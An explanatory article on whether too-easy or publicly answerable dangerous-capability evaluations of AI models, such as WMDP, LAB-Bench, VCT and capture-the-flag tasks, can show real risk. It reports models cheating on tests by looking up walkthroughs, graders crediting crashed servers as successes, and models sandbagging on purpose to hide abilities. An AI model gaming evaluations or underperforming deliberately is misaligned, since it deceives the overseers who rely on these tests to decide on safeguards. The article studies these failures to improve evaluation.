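# Can AI risk evaluations that are too easy, or whose answers are public, still show real danger?

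## What does a test of dangerous capability claim to measure?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model has an ability that could let it, or a person using it, cause severe harm. Testers' main concerns include models helping to make biological or chemical weapons and breaking into computer systems. Most of the models are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. They answer questions, write code and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks with many steps. Testers cannot ask a model to help with a real weapon and see what happens, so they set safer tasks, such as answering exam questions on virology or breaking into a practice computer, and infer the danger from the score. That inference is harder to defend when the tasks are much easier than causing the real harm, or when their answers are on the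 internet.

In the broad sense, an evaluation is any procedure that tests what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is a narrower kind of test, with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that let people compare models. Usage varies, however. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, and notes that others call such a set a benchmark and use "evaluation" only for the testing activity as a whole.

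Developers test their own models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the strong claim that every major laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for oversight. Governments also test models, in Britain through the AI Security Institute. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, works with leading American developers to evaluate frontier models, the most capable of their time. CAISI drew on that work for the draft guidance it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. Both countries belong to the International Network, which nine countries and the European Union set up in November 2024. Independent evaluators, such as the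 non-profit research organisation METR, make up the rest of the field.

The results of dangerous-capability tests affect whether a developer releases a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, asked developers in its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) to measure the misuse risk of a planned deployment and reduce it before deploying. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also addresses the quality of the tests, expecting evaluations to be reproducible, to measure soundly under test conditions, and to produce results that carry over to the real world.

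### From a score to a risk

The argument from a test result to a danger has several steps. In a capture-the-flag task, for example, the tester hides a string of characters, the flag, on a practice computer with a security weakness. The model has to exploit the weakness, find the string and report it. If the tester observes that the model reports the right string, the tester might infer that the model can find and exploit weaknesses of this kind, that it could do so against a real company's network, and that releasing it would therefore lead to more successful attacks.

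A correct answer does not show capability if the model never exploited the weakness. Many of these exercises come from public competitions, and people post their solutions. *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) reports that CAISI staff searched their records of past tests and found models that had looked up walkthroughs and answers online. Those models submitted the correct flag without using the skill it was supposed to prove. A low score can also mislead, because a model may miss the flag when a tool crashes, the prompt suits it badly, or it refuses the request. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) notes that low scores sometimes reflect such incidental failures rather than a lack of ability. Evaluators try to guard against this through elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance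 with better prompts, tools or further training, but they can never be sure they have done enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that performance depends so heavily on the chosen examples and prompts that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task.

Even if a model passes a hacking test without cheating, a company's network differs from a practice computer. The network may have no weakness to exploit, staff may be watching for intruders, and no string of characters appears to confirm success. One weak point in a long operation can make it fail despite strengths everywhere else. But real conditions can also favour the attacker, who may have months to spend, paid infrastructure and rare expertise. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that testing organisations may be unable to simulate those resources. A tester who infers real-world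 danger from a model's capability can therefore overestimate or underestimate it.

The step from use to risk depends on factors outside the model. The same institute observed that harming the public often requires a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. The others may require physical equipment, a means of distribution or difficult physical work. Criminals may also already have better tools. The institute therefore limited its guidance to marginal risk, the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. If a free program already exploits the weakness in our example, a model that can do the same adds little risk, even if its skill is real.

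The argument holds only if all three steps hold. If each has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument has about a 51 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). When a step fails, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. For example, a model that copied the flag might have been able to find it by solving the challenge.

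Researchers use several terms for whether these steps are sound. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Rabanser and colleagues, 2026) calls a score internally valid if it reflects the underlying capability, and externally valid if that capability carries over to the intended setting. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between construct and ecological validity, and adds inference validity, which concerns the claims that a measurement justifies. The last step gets less attention than the others, though *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) includes it among three questions to ask about any safety evaluation: whether its designers have defined the property clearly, whether the task captures that property, and whether the property is connected to the harm that prompted the test.

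### Construct and validity

The vocabulary comes from psychology, which has long had to measure attributes that can't be observed directly. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it, and introduced the term "construct validity". Two of its members explained the term in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which defines a construct as an attribute that people are assumed to have and that their test performance is assumed to reflect. For AI models, the construct is the property a test is meant to measure, such as the ability to exploit software weaknesses, as distinct from the score. Validity is the extent to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of the score.

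The committee needed a new term because the two older approaches worked well only where psychologists had something firm to check a test against. An employer can give applicants a block puzzle, see later who does the job well, and compute how closely puzzle scores match job performance, even if the puzzle has nothing to do with the job. Or the test makers can define all the material that matters, such as the spelling words of a school year, and draw a fair sample from it. Construct validation is for cases in which neither a later outcome nor a body of material is fully adequate to define the quality being tested.

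Tests of dangerous capability can almost never be checked against the outcome they concern, because that would take an actual attack or a faithful rehearsal of one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted that realistically imitating malicious actors can itself be prohibitively dangerous or unethical. Controlled trials of what people achieve with a model's help come closer, but they also stop before any harm occurs. There is also no agreed list of all the tasks that would make up "the ability to help build a weapon".

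The remaining evidence is indirect, and Cronbach and Meehl showed how it accumulates. They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. They then need to look for results that the two explanations predict differently. Ambition becomes less plausible if scores barely correlate with social class or career aims, and anxiety becomes more plausible if students with higher scores are also rated as more tense by other people. The same reasoning applies to a score on virology questions. The score may well predict scores on other virology questions, but anyone who claims that it measures the ability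 to assist a weapon-maker has to test that explanation against the possibility that it measures memory for textbooks.

"Is this test valid?" is therefore a poorly formed question, because a single test can support some inferences and not others. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Forty years later, Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) built a general theory on that idea. It treats validity as a property of what the scores mean, and judging validity includes judging both how people interpret the scores and how they act on them. For example, results from a set of hacking exercises might be good grounds for saying that this year's model beats last year's at such exercises, but poor grounds for releasing it without safeguards.

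Messick also described two ways a measurement can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, something else affects the scores. It can make the test harder, as when a history exam requires so much reading that poor readers who know their history score badly, or easier, as when a musician in a sight-reading test already knows the piece. Underrepresentation is the main problem with overly simple tests, while the main problem with tests whose answers can be found is irrelevant variance that makes them easier.

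The analogy with people is limited because examiners of humans rely, often without saying so, on long experience of which abilities go together. Somebody who can answer advanced laboratory questions has usually spent time in a laboratory, but a language model has not. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cautions against assuming that these systems match our intuitions about human behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report* describes their capabilities as jagged, meaning strong on some tasks and weak on others that people would not expect to be harder. An inference that is routine for a human candidate may therefore need separate evidence for a model.

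### How a test can be too simple

One reason for using simple tests is that testing a harmful task directly can be dangerous. Evaluators therefore often use proxy tasks, which are safer or cheaper tasks that stand in for the harmful one. For example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls it a proxy evaluation for hazardous knowledge. Another reason is convenience. The International Network warns that automating grading pulls evaluators towards whatever a machine can score, at the expense of what they wanted to know.

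A test may require only recall. Multiple-choice questions on virology can show that a model recognises correct statements, but not that it can plan an experiment or work out why one failed. This limitation has little to do with how hard the questions are, since even a quiz that specialists struggle with can be a very simple stand-in for laboratory work.

Other tests involve practical work but cover only one of the many steps a harmful project may require, such as designing part of an experiment or exploiting a known weakness. Passing one doesn't show whether the model can do the other steps, or whether it can carry out the whole project over days or weeks when an early error spoils the later work.

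Testers also often strip down the environment. The practice computer has no defenders and few irrelevant files, and the goal is clear from the start. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that real tasks often have fuzzy objectives and outcomes that are hard to measure, and that complex, interactive surroundings are hard to approximate in evaluations. But stripping down the environment can make a task harder, since a tester who cuts off the internet removes documentation and software that a real attacker would use.

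Finally, the scoring may give a model credit for a task it hasn't done. In one of CAISI's internal cyber benchmarks, the model was supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability. Some models instead crashed the target server by generic means, and the automatic grader counted that as success, though a human judge would have seen at once that they had not done the intended task. Hamin and Edelman found such false successes in at least 4.8 percent of the benchmark's logs.

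This makes a pass harder to interpret. The U.S. AI Safety Institute described the typical case, in which a cheap early benchmark suggests a dangerous capability but more rigorous, realistic tests do not confirm it. A simple test can still be useful, because a model that fails the easy version will probably fail the hard one too. Simple tests therefore often provide better evidence that danger is unlikely (rule-out evidence) than that it is likely (rule-in evidence).

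### Two meanings of "publicly solvable"

Critics sometimes dismiss a test by arguing that anybody could find the answers. They may mean that the model has access to the answers to the test's own items, either from its training data or by looking them up during the test. Or they may mean that anyone can find the hazardous knowledge behind the items in a library or with a search engine. These two complaints are easy to confuse, but they affect different steps of the argument.

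When the answers are available to a model, its score overstates the skill being tested, as with Messick's musician. Evaluators can keep questions or answers private, block internet access where the task does not need it, and read the records of what the model did.

None of those measures helps if the knowledge itself is public. A test on textbook microbiology may keep its answers secret and measure a model's knowledge accurately, but the result may still have little bearing on risk because the textbook was already available. The test then needs to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the other resources they have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the incremental change in a user's capacity to cause harm, and criticizes current evaluations for rarely measuring it against conventional tools. Public facts can still be of little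 use to a beginner if they are scattered over hundreds of technical papers, and a model that collects them, explains them and corrects the beginner's misunderstandings might provide considerable uplift.

A capture-the-flag task with a published walkthrough has the opposite problem. Its score may be worthless as a measurement, because the model could have copied the solution. But the task was meant to detect skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses that nobody has written up. That skill is not public, and a model that had it could add considerably to the risk.

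## What does passing or failing an easy test show?

In 2024 Luca Righetti, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that failing a test of dangerous capability suggests a model is safe, but passing one doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. He imagined a company trying to find out whether its new model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon.

The company might begin with knowledge questions. By 2024 models already did very well on biology olympiad questions, but a sceptic could say that the models were repeating facts anyone can look up. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, had experts write questions whose answers a search engine would not find. The best models matched doctoral students who had an hour for each question and free use of the internet. But those questions measured only knowledge. Laboratory workers also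 have to adapt written procedures (protocols) to their own equipment and work out what went wrong when an experiment fails.

A harder test would therefore ask the model to troubleshoot protocols. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science, had written one, and models did much worse on it than researchers with doctorates, which was reassuring. But if a later model passed, the company would not know whether a beginner could ask the right questions or had the manual skill to follow the advice. It would have to test whether the model could mentor novices in a real laboratory, and sceptics could object that the exercises were easier than making a weapon. At each stage the company could stop if the model failed, but would need a harder test if it passed. Righetti proposed working backwards from a trial so demanding that a pass would justify costly precautions.

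The troubleshooting test stopped being reassuring within weeks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored 81 percent on ProtocolQA, FutureHouse's multiple-choice troubleshooting test. Human experts with internet access had scored about 79 percent, as Righetti's *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024) pointed out. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

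### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, explains the asymmetry. After a test, the odds that a model is dangerous equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the test result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

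As an invented example, suppose 10 percent of new models are dangerous, so the odds that a new model is dangerous are 1 to 9. On an easy test, 99 percent of dangerous models and 80 percent of harmless ones pass. On a hard test, 70 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of harmless ones pass.

| Invented example | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 99% | 70% |
| Harmless models that pass | 80% | 5% |
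| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.24 | 14 |
| Likelihood ratio of a fail | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Probability of danger after a pass | 12% | 61% |
| Probability of danger after a fail | 0.6% | 3.4% |

Counting models gives the same answer as the formula. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. On the easy test, 99 of the 819 models that pass are dangerous, or about 12 percent, and so is 1 of the 181 that fail. On the hard test, 70 of the 115 models that pass are dangerous, and so are 30 of the 885 that fail.

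The easy test is therefore better for ruling danger out, but a pass is weak evidence of danger because so many harmless models pass too. A pass on the hard test is stronger evidence, though a fail is less reassuring because three in ten dangerous models also fail. In reality nobody knows these pass rates, because evaluators have no set of known dangerous models to try a test on. They have to estimate the rates by reasoning about what the harm requires.

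An easy test also becomes less informative over time, because more harmless models pass it as ordinary models improve. If 98 percent of harmless models passed, and the share of dangerous models stayed the same, a pass would raise the probability of danger from 10 percent to only 10.1 percent. A fail would lower it to about 5 percent instead of 0.6 percent, because one of the 19 models that still failed would be dangerous. Evaluators would seldom get even that reassurance, because few models would fail.

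Running many easy tests adds almost no evidence beyond the first if they all draw on the same textbook knowledge, because a harmless model that passes one will pass nearly all of them. If harmless models that passed one test were no more likely than other harmless models to pass the rest, ten passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.24, would multiply the odds of danger by about 8.4 and raise the probability to 48 percent. Ten copies of a single test would leave it at 12 percent. For ten similar tests, the probability lies somewhere between 12 and 48 percent, depending on how much they overlap.

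That overlap is hard to judge from descriptions of the tests. In a comment on Righetti's post, the creator of BioLP-bench, another troubleshooting test, compared its results with those of ProtocolQA. GPT-4o and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same on ProtocolQA (53 and 48 percent), but on BioLP-bench GPT-4o scored 17 percent and Claude 7 percent. The commenter said that nobody knew why, and concluded that the tests might not measure what their designers thought.

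### What makes a failure reassuring

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) come close to reversing Righetti's argument that a failure is the more informative result. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that a success proves that a model has a capability, while a failure is not strong evidence that it lacks one.

The two positions are compatible, because Barnett and Thiergart are discussing the tested task and Righetti is discussing the harm. A genuine pass shows that the model can do the task, but not that it can cause the harm. A model that fails may still be able to do the task with better prompts or tools. A fail therefore shows that the model can't cause the harm only if the harm requires the task and the prompts and tools were good enough to reveal what the model can do.

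Righetti raised much the same question about OpenAI's evidence on o1-preview. OpenAI had concluded that the model could help trained experts plan an attack but could not meaningfully help a novice, who would need hands-on skills that a model cannot replace. OpenAI's laboratory study was unfinished, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests. Righetti argued that these tests would support the conclusion about novices if they were clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly failed them.

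ProtocolQA was easy enough for a failure to be reassuring, but the model did as well as the experts. On a second test, about practical knowledge that papers often leave out, a near-final version of the model scored 69 percent. OpenAI published no expert score, so nobody outside the company could tell whether that was a failure. The model did clearly worse than experts only on the third test, about multi-step DNA experiments, where it scored 39 percent and they scored about 60. But that test was so hard that experts needed specialised software and up to an hour per question, and some of the weapons in question do not involve such work, so a model could fail it and still be useful to a novice.

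Models' abilities are uneven, so a model that fails an easy task may still manage a harder one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the task set. To rule out a harm because a model failed an easy task, evaluators therefore have to show that the harm requires that task.

They also have to show that the model would need to do the task alone. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o by itself scored about zero on long written questions about biological threats. A month earlier, it had reported that novices using GPT-4o scored 50 to 70 percent on such questions, compared with 20 to 30 percent for novices with only the internet. Righetti cautioned that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the scoring in between. If it had not, GPT-4o considerably helped people who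 could question it step by step, even though it failed alone.

### When a model could have passed

Barnett and Thiergart's main example of weak elicitation, where a test fails to bring out a model's full ability, comes from cybersecurity. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of one common type of software flaw. A Google team then gave the same model better tools in a project called Naptime, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

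Suppose that, in the invented example, poor prompts and tools cause a fifth of the models that could pass the easy test to fail it, whether they are dangerous or harmless. A pass is still equally strong evidence of danger, because the pass rates of dangerous and harmless models have fallen in the same proportion. But a fail, which was the easy test's useful result, is now weaker evidence of safety. About 21 of the 100 dangerous models fail instead of one, so a fail lowers the probability of danger to only about 6 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

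Evaluators can also cause failures by limiting how much computation a model may use. They measure this in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare a small token budget to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual size. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly, and replaced the earlier parts of long attempts with summaries so the models could keep working. Scores rose substantially in cybersecurity, mathematics and several other fields.

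AISI, where McFadyen and colleagues work, found that models could solve some of its narrow cyber tasks, about 8 percent, only when they had at least 10 million tokens. A longer simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that leading models succeed 80 percent of the time on cyber tasks that take a human about 2 hours when the budget is 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about 14 hours when it is 50 million.

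Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from extra computation than older ones, so an evaluator who never raises the budget may underestimate each generation by more than the last. On a set of medical questions, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget. The cyber runs also told models whether they had succeeded, which an attacker might not find out so easily. This feedback could make models look more capable than they would be in a real attack, but a test meant to rule out danger is better off overestimating models than underestimating them.

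How much elicitation is enough depends on who might misuse the model. McFadyen and colleagues observe that results at high budgets indicate what well-resourced groups could achieve, while results at low budgets indicate what almost anyone could. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades developers partly on whether they can justify that their elicitation matches the efforts of likely attackers. One developer that promised to take attackers' resources into account scored 75 percent on that criterion rather than full marks, partly because it did not say what resources it assumed attackers had. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state, and that if the model itself leaks, attackers are in nearly the same position as evaluators.

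A practical check is to keep raising the token budget until the score stops rising. This costs money, and AISI notes that too large a budget wastes it on tokens that achieve nothing. A plateau is not conclusive, because a time limit or a cap on steps can also cause one. Elicitation techniques may also improve after release. Claude 3 had not reached the warning level on any of Anthropic's hard CBRN tests, but the company allowed for later improvements by estimating a 30 percent chance that the model would reach it on at least one test within three months. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that evaluators who publish a score without describing the elicitation are really making a claim about a testing configuration.

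The same doubt affects current decisions. In 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), agreed, based on the public evidence. But it questioned one automated test, in which human participants had two to three hours and the model had one million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, and asked Anthropic to increase the model's token budget or show how its score changed with the budget.

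### Deliberate underperformance

Poor elicitation can make any model fail, but deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", may be concentrated among the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that recognises a test for hacking ability and does badly on purpose, so that its developer leaves it with weak security. Suppose that, in the invented example, half of the dangerous models able to pass the easy test failed it on purpose. About 50 dangerous models would then fail, along with 180 harmless ones, so a fail would *raise* the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 to 22 percent.

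The figure of one half is arbitrary, but models have behaved this way in experiments. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in 2024 that some models had strategically underperformed on tests of dangerous capability. Further training on a task may bring out an ability that a model is hiding. According to Barnett and Thiergart, this could work where people can supply good examples, as they can for known software vulnerabilities. It would not work for skills that no human has, because nobody could write the examples. They consider hidden ability a more serious problem for risks from autonomous AI than for human misuse, because people can only misuse abilities they can draw out of a model, while a model acting for itself might use abilities that no tester had found.

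### Tests as a lower bound

If failures are this hard to interpret, one cautious response is to treat test results as a minimum. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) builds a mathematical model of testing on that idea. The model places dangerous capabilities on a single scale and orders tests by the level of danger each can detect. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. In the model, tests for levels above an AI system's true level never detect danger, and tests for levels below it sometimes miss it, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

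How far it falls short depends on how sensitive the tests are to danger at each point on the scale. If sensitivity has a constant value *k*, the chance that evaluators detect nothing across a stretch of length *d* is e^(−*kd*). The average shortfall then settles at 1/*k*, so doubling the sensitivity halves it.

In one illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the danger threshold is 5. Evaluators whose tests are modestly but evenly sensitive across the scale have just under a 10 percent chance of failing to detect that systems have crossed the threshold by the time they reach level 10. If sensitivity falls sharply above level 6 because nobody has built the harder tests, that chance rises to 40 percent. If the threshold itself is in the poorly tested region, the chance exceeds 80 percent, even for evaluators whose tests at the lower levels are four times as sensitive.

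If evaluators spend their whole budget on tests for severe dangers, they see little until systems are near or past the threshold, so they get no early warning from a trend and have little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues therefore advise dividing a fixed budget between tests for higher levels of danger and tests near the current estimated frontier. They add that evaluators who start late must spend more in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger.

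The advice is sensible, but Bova and colleagues' model leaves out the main difficulty with easy passes. It assumes no false positives, so passing a test for a given level of danger always means the danger is at that level. Yet when people disagree about a high quiz score, they disagree about which level it shows. The model also assumes that new tests give results independent of the old ones at the same level, which would not be true of ten quizzes on the same textbook. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They also did not estimate the sensitivity of any real test, so their percentages only illustrate how gaps in testing matter.

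### Easy tests as early warnings

Defenders of easy tests can accept all of this and reply that a pass need not prove anything. The developer avoids the expense of elaborate trials while models fail the easy test, and runs the harder test once a model passes. This works if models pass the easy test before they become dangerous, and if the harder test is ready by then or the developer waits for it. Even weak elicitation may be acceptable if models pass the easy test long enough before they become dangerous.

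The logic is sound, but it requires a gap in time between the warning and the danger. Barnett and Thiergart describe how this gap can be too short or absent. A model may pass both levels between one evaluation and the next, or the easier ability may arrive at the same time as the dangerous one because both have a common cause. Better elicitation tools, for example, might raise performance on easy and hard tasks together. A developer who cannot predict the gap has to set the warning level low and then run the expensive test more often.

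In biology, warning signs appeared well before firmer evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which did clearly better than an earlier model on some proxy tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards while it was still working out whether the model needed them. These safeguards are designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* quotes the company's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

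Nine months later the uncertainty remained. In announcing a new version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer use those tests to make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had some reason to stress the ambiguity, since it was explaining why it had revised its commitments. Still, a trial that takes longer than the interval between models can't serve as the harder test in an early-warning system unless the developer is willing to wait for the results. The easy tests were still useful, because they led Anthropic to add safeguards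 before it knew whether the risk was high.

In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. By September 2026 the prediction had partly come true. Anthropic already treated several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic training. It still made an inability argument about novel weapons, but this rested mostly on the judgement of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 knew of no new automated test for help with novel weapons since May. They warned that expert evaluations may become impractical as models improve faster and there is less time to test them before release.

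## What do near-perfect scores on biology question tests mean?

The quick biology tests that models now pass are mostly sets of questions with an answer key. They are easy to repeat and compare, and developers have relied on them heavily. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (June 2025) reviewed the published evidence of eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* By their count, automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages come from small numbers of tests, such as four of ten for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and four of five for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta gave almost no details of its tests, and Ho and Berg found no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

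Outsiders depended on the question sets even more than these shares suggest, because the other tests were hard to interpret. In one Anthropic trial, people using only the internet scored 25 percent, and the company set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125 percent. Anthropic did not explain whether scores could exceed 100 percent. With a question set, readers can usually look at sample questions and judge what a score measures.

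### What the questions ask

Three benchmarks appeared most often in the developers' reports. The first was WMDP, a proxy test of hazardous knowledge that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Academics and consultants wrote its four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The biology part had 1,520 questions at first and has 1,273 in the later release. Because the team could not publish dangerous information, it wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to that information, is close to it or is part of it. It then removed whatever experts flagged as sensitive.

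Li and colleagues also wanted a way to measure "unlearning", the removal of hazardous knowledge from a model after training. Ho and Berg suspect that this is why many of the questions are more like science quiz questions than laboratory problems.

Li and colleagues checked whether the public questions could stand in for more dangerous ones by using 122 sensitive biology questions that they had withheld. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning. This supports using public scores to estimate scores on the withheld questions, but not to estimate whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary sequence of steps.

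FutureHouse designed the second benchmark, LAB-Bench, to test whether a model could be a useful research assistant. Its multiple-choice questions cover DNA and protein sequences, scientific figures, cloning experiments and laboratory protocols. In 2024, o1-preview matched the experts on the protocol questions, called ProtocolQA. The question writers planted errors in published protocols and asked the model to find the errors. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors are much like the ones that spoil real experiments. They also point out that a malicious person could look up the correct protocol.

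The biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote the third, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its 322 questions, many with images, concern practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment has failed. The writers aimed for questions whose answers are not on the internet and often depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and rarely write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own sub-fields. Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about real-world risk than the other two.

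The scoring method helps explain why experts average only 22.1 percent. In the format SecureBio recommends, the test-taker sees a list of statements and gets credit only for selecting all the correct ones and none of the others. If, for illustration, every question had five statements, someone who judged each statement correctly 74 percent of the time would get 22 percent of the questions right (0.74⁵), and someone who was right 88 percent of the time would get 53 percent. A score of 50 percent on VCT can therefore reflect much more knowledge than the same score on a test with four options, where guessing yields 25 percent.

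According to Ho and Berg, the questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. This may partly explain the virologists' low average. Some of their "errors" may be disagreements with the person who wrote the answer key, and a model that outscores them may partly be better at predicting that person's answers.

### Which tests are saturated

By June 2025 WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated, meaning that the leading models scored so near the maximum that the tests no longer separated them. On WMDP, human experts scored 60 percent and OpenAI's o1 scored about 87 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, ten times each on eight biology benchmarks and found signs of saturation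 on WMDP's biology questions and two broader question sets. The best models also beat the experts on LAB-Bench's cloning questions, multi-step DNA problems on which o1-preview had done clearly worse than people in September 2024.

A high score on WMDP is weak evidence of danger. When Li and colleagues published the benchmark in March 2024, Zephyr-7B, a small model that anyone could download, scored 65.5 percent on the biology questions. If the expert baseline of 60 percent applies to that version of the test, a model far weaker than the leading ones had already beaten the experts.

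VCT is different because models overtook the experts while still scoring far below the maximum. Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models described VCT as saturated because the models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake. The highest score at the time was 43.8 percent, by OpenAI's o3, and it is implausible that more than half of the questions are faulty after such extensive review. A test can still distinguish between models that score well above human experts.

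In April 2026 SecureBio spent a week testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, with the company's filters for biological content switched off. The model scored 52.0 percent on VCT, the highest result SecureBio had recorded, and did better than every expert who had taken the test. It also took three newer tests:

| SecureBio test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology and troubleshooting | 52.0% |
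| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with high-concern pathogens | 64.7% |
| World Class Biology | Rare knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2% |

These scores are far from perfect, although GPT-5.5 outscored nearly all the human experts on each test. That comparison is rough because many experts answered only some of the questions. On World Class Biology, the one person who outscored the model answered two questions.

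Refusals make it harder to compare models. SecureBio corrects for them by scoring only the questions that a model answered. On that basis, Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on both the molecular biology and the pathogen tests, but it had refused more than half of the molecular biology questions and over 90 percent of the pathogen questions. The questions a model answers are unlikely to be a typical sample, so the corrected score cannot show which model has more knowledge. SecureBio also gave GPT-5.5 practical computer tasks, such as using protein-design software, and found the results less conclusive, partly because the model refused so many of the tasks.

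Newer and harder tests will probably become saturated as well. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks from developers' technical reports and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones more likely to be. Benchmarks put together by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones, but keeping the test data private made no difference. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes its World Class Biology and molecular biology tests as non-public. That may protect them from leaks, but this evidence suggests it will not stop models from reaching near-perfect scores.

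### Answering without the question

A high score on a multiple-choice test may also come from the way the options are worded. Question writers often add detail to make the correct option precise, so test-takers can guess by choosing the longest answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that this method, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, compared with the experts' 60 percent.

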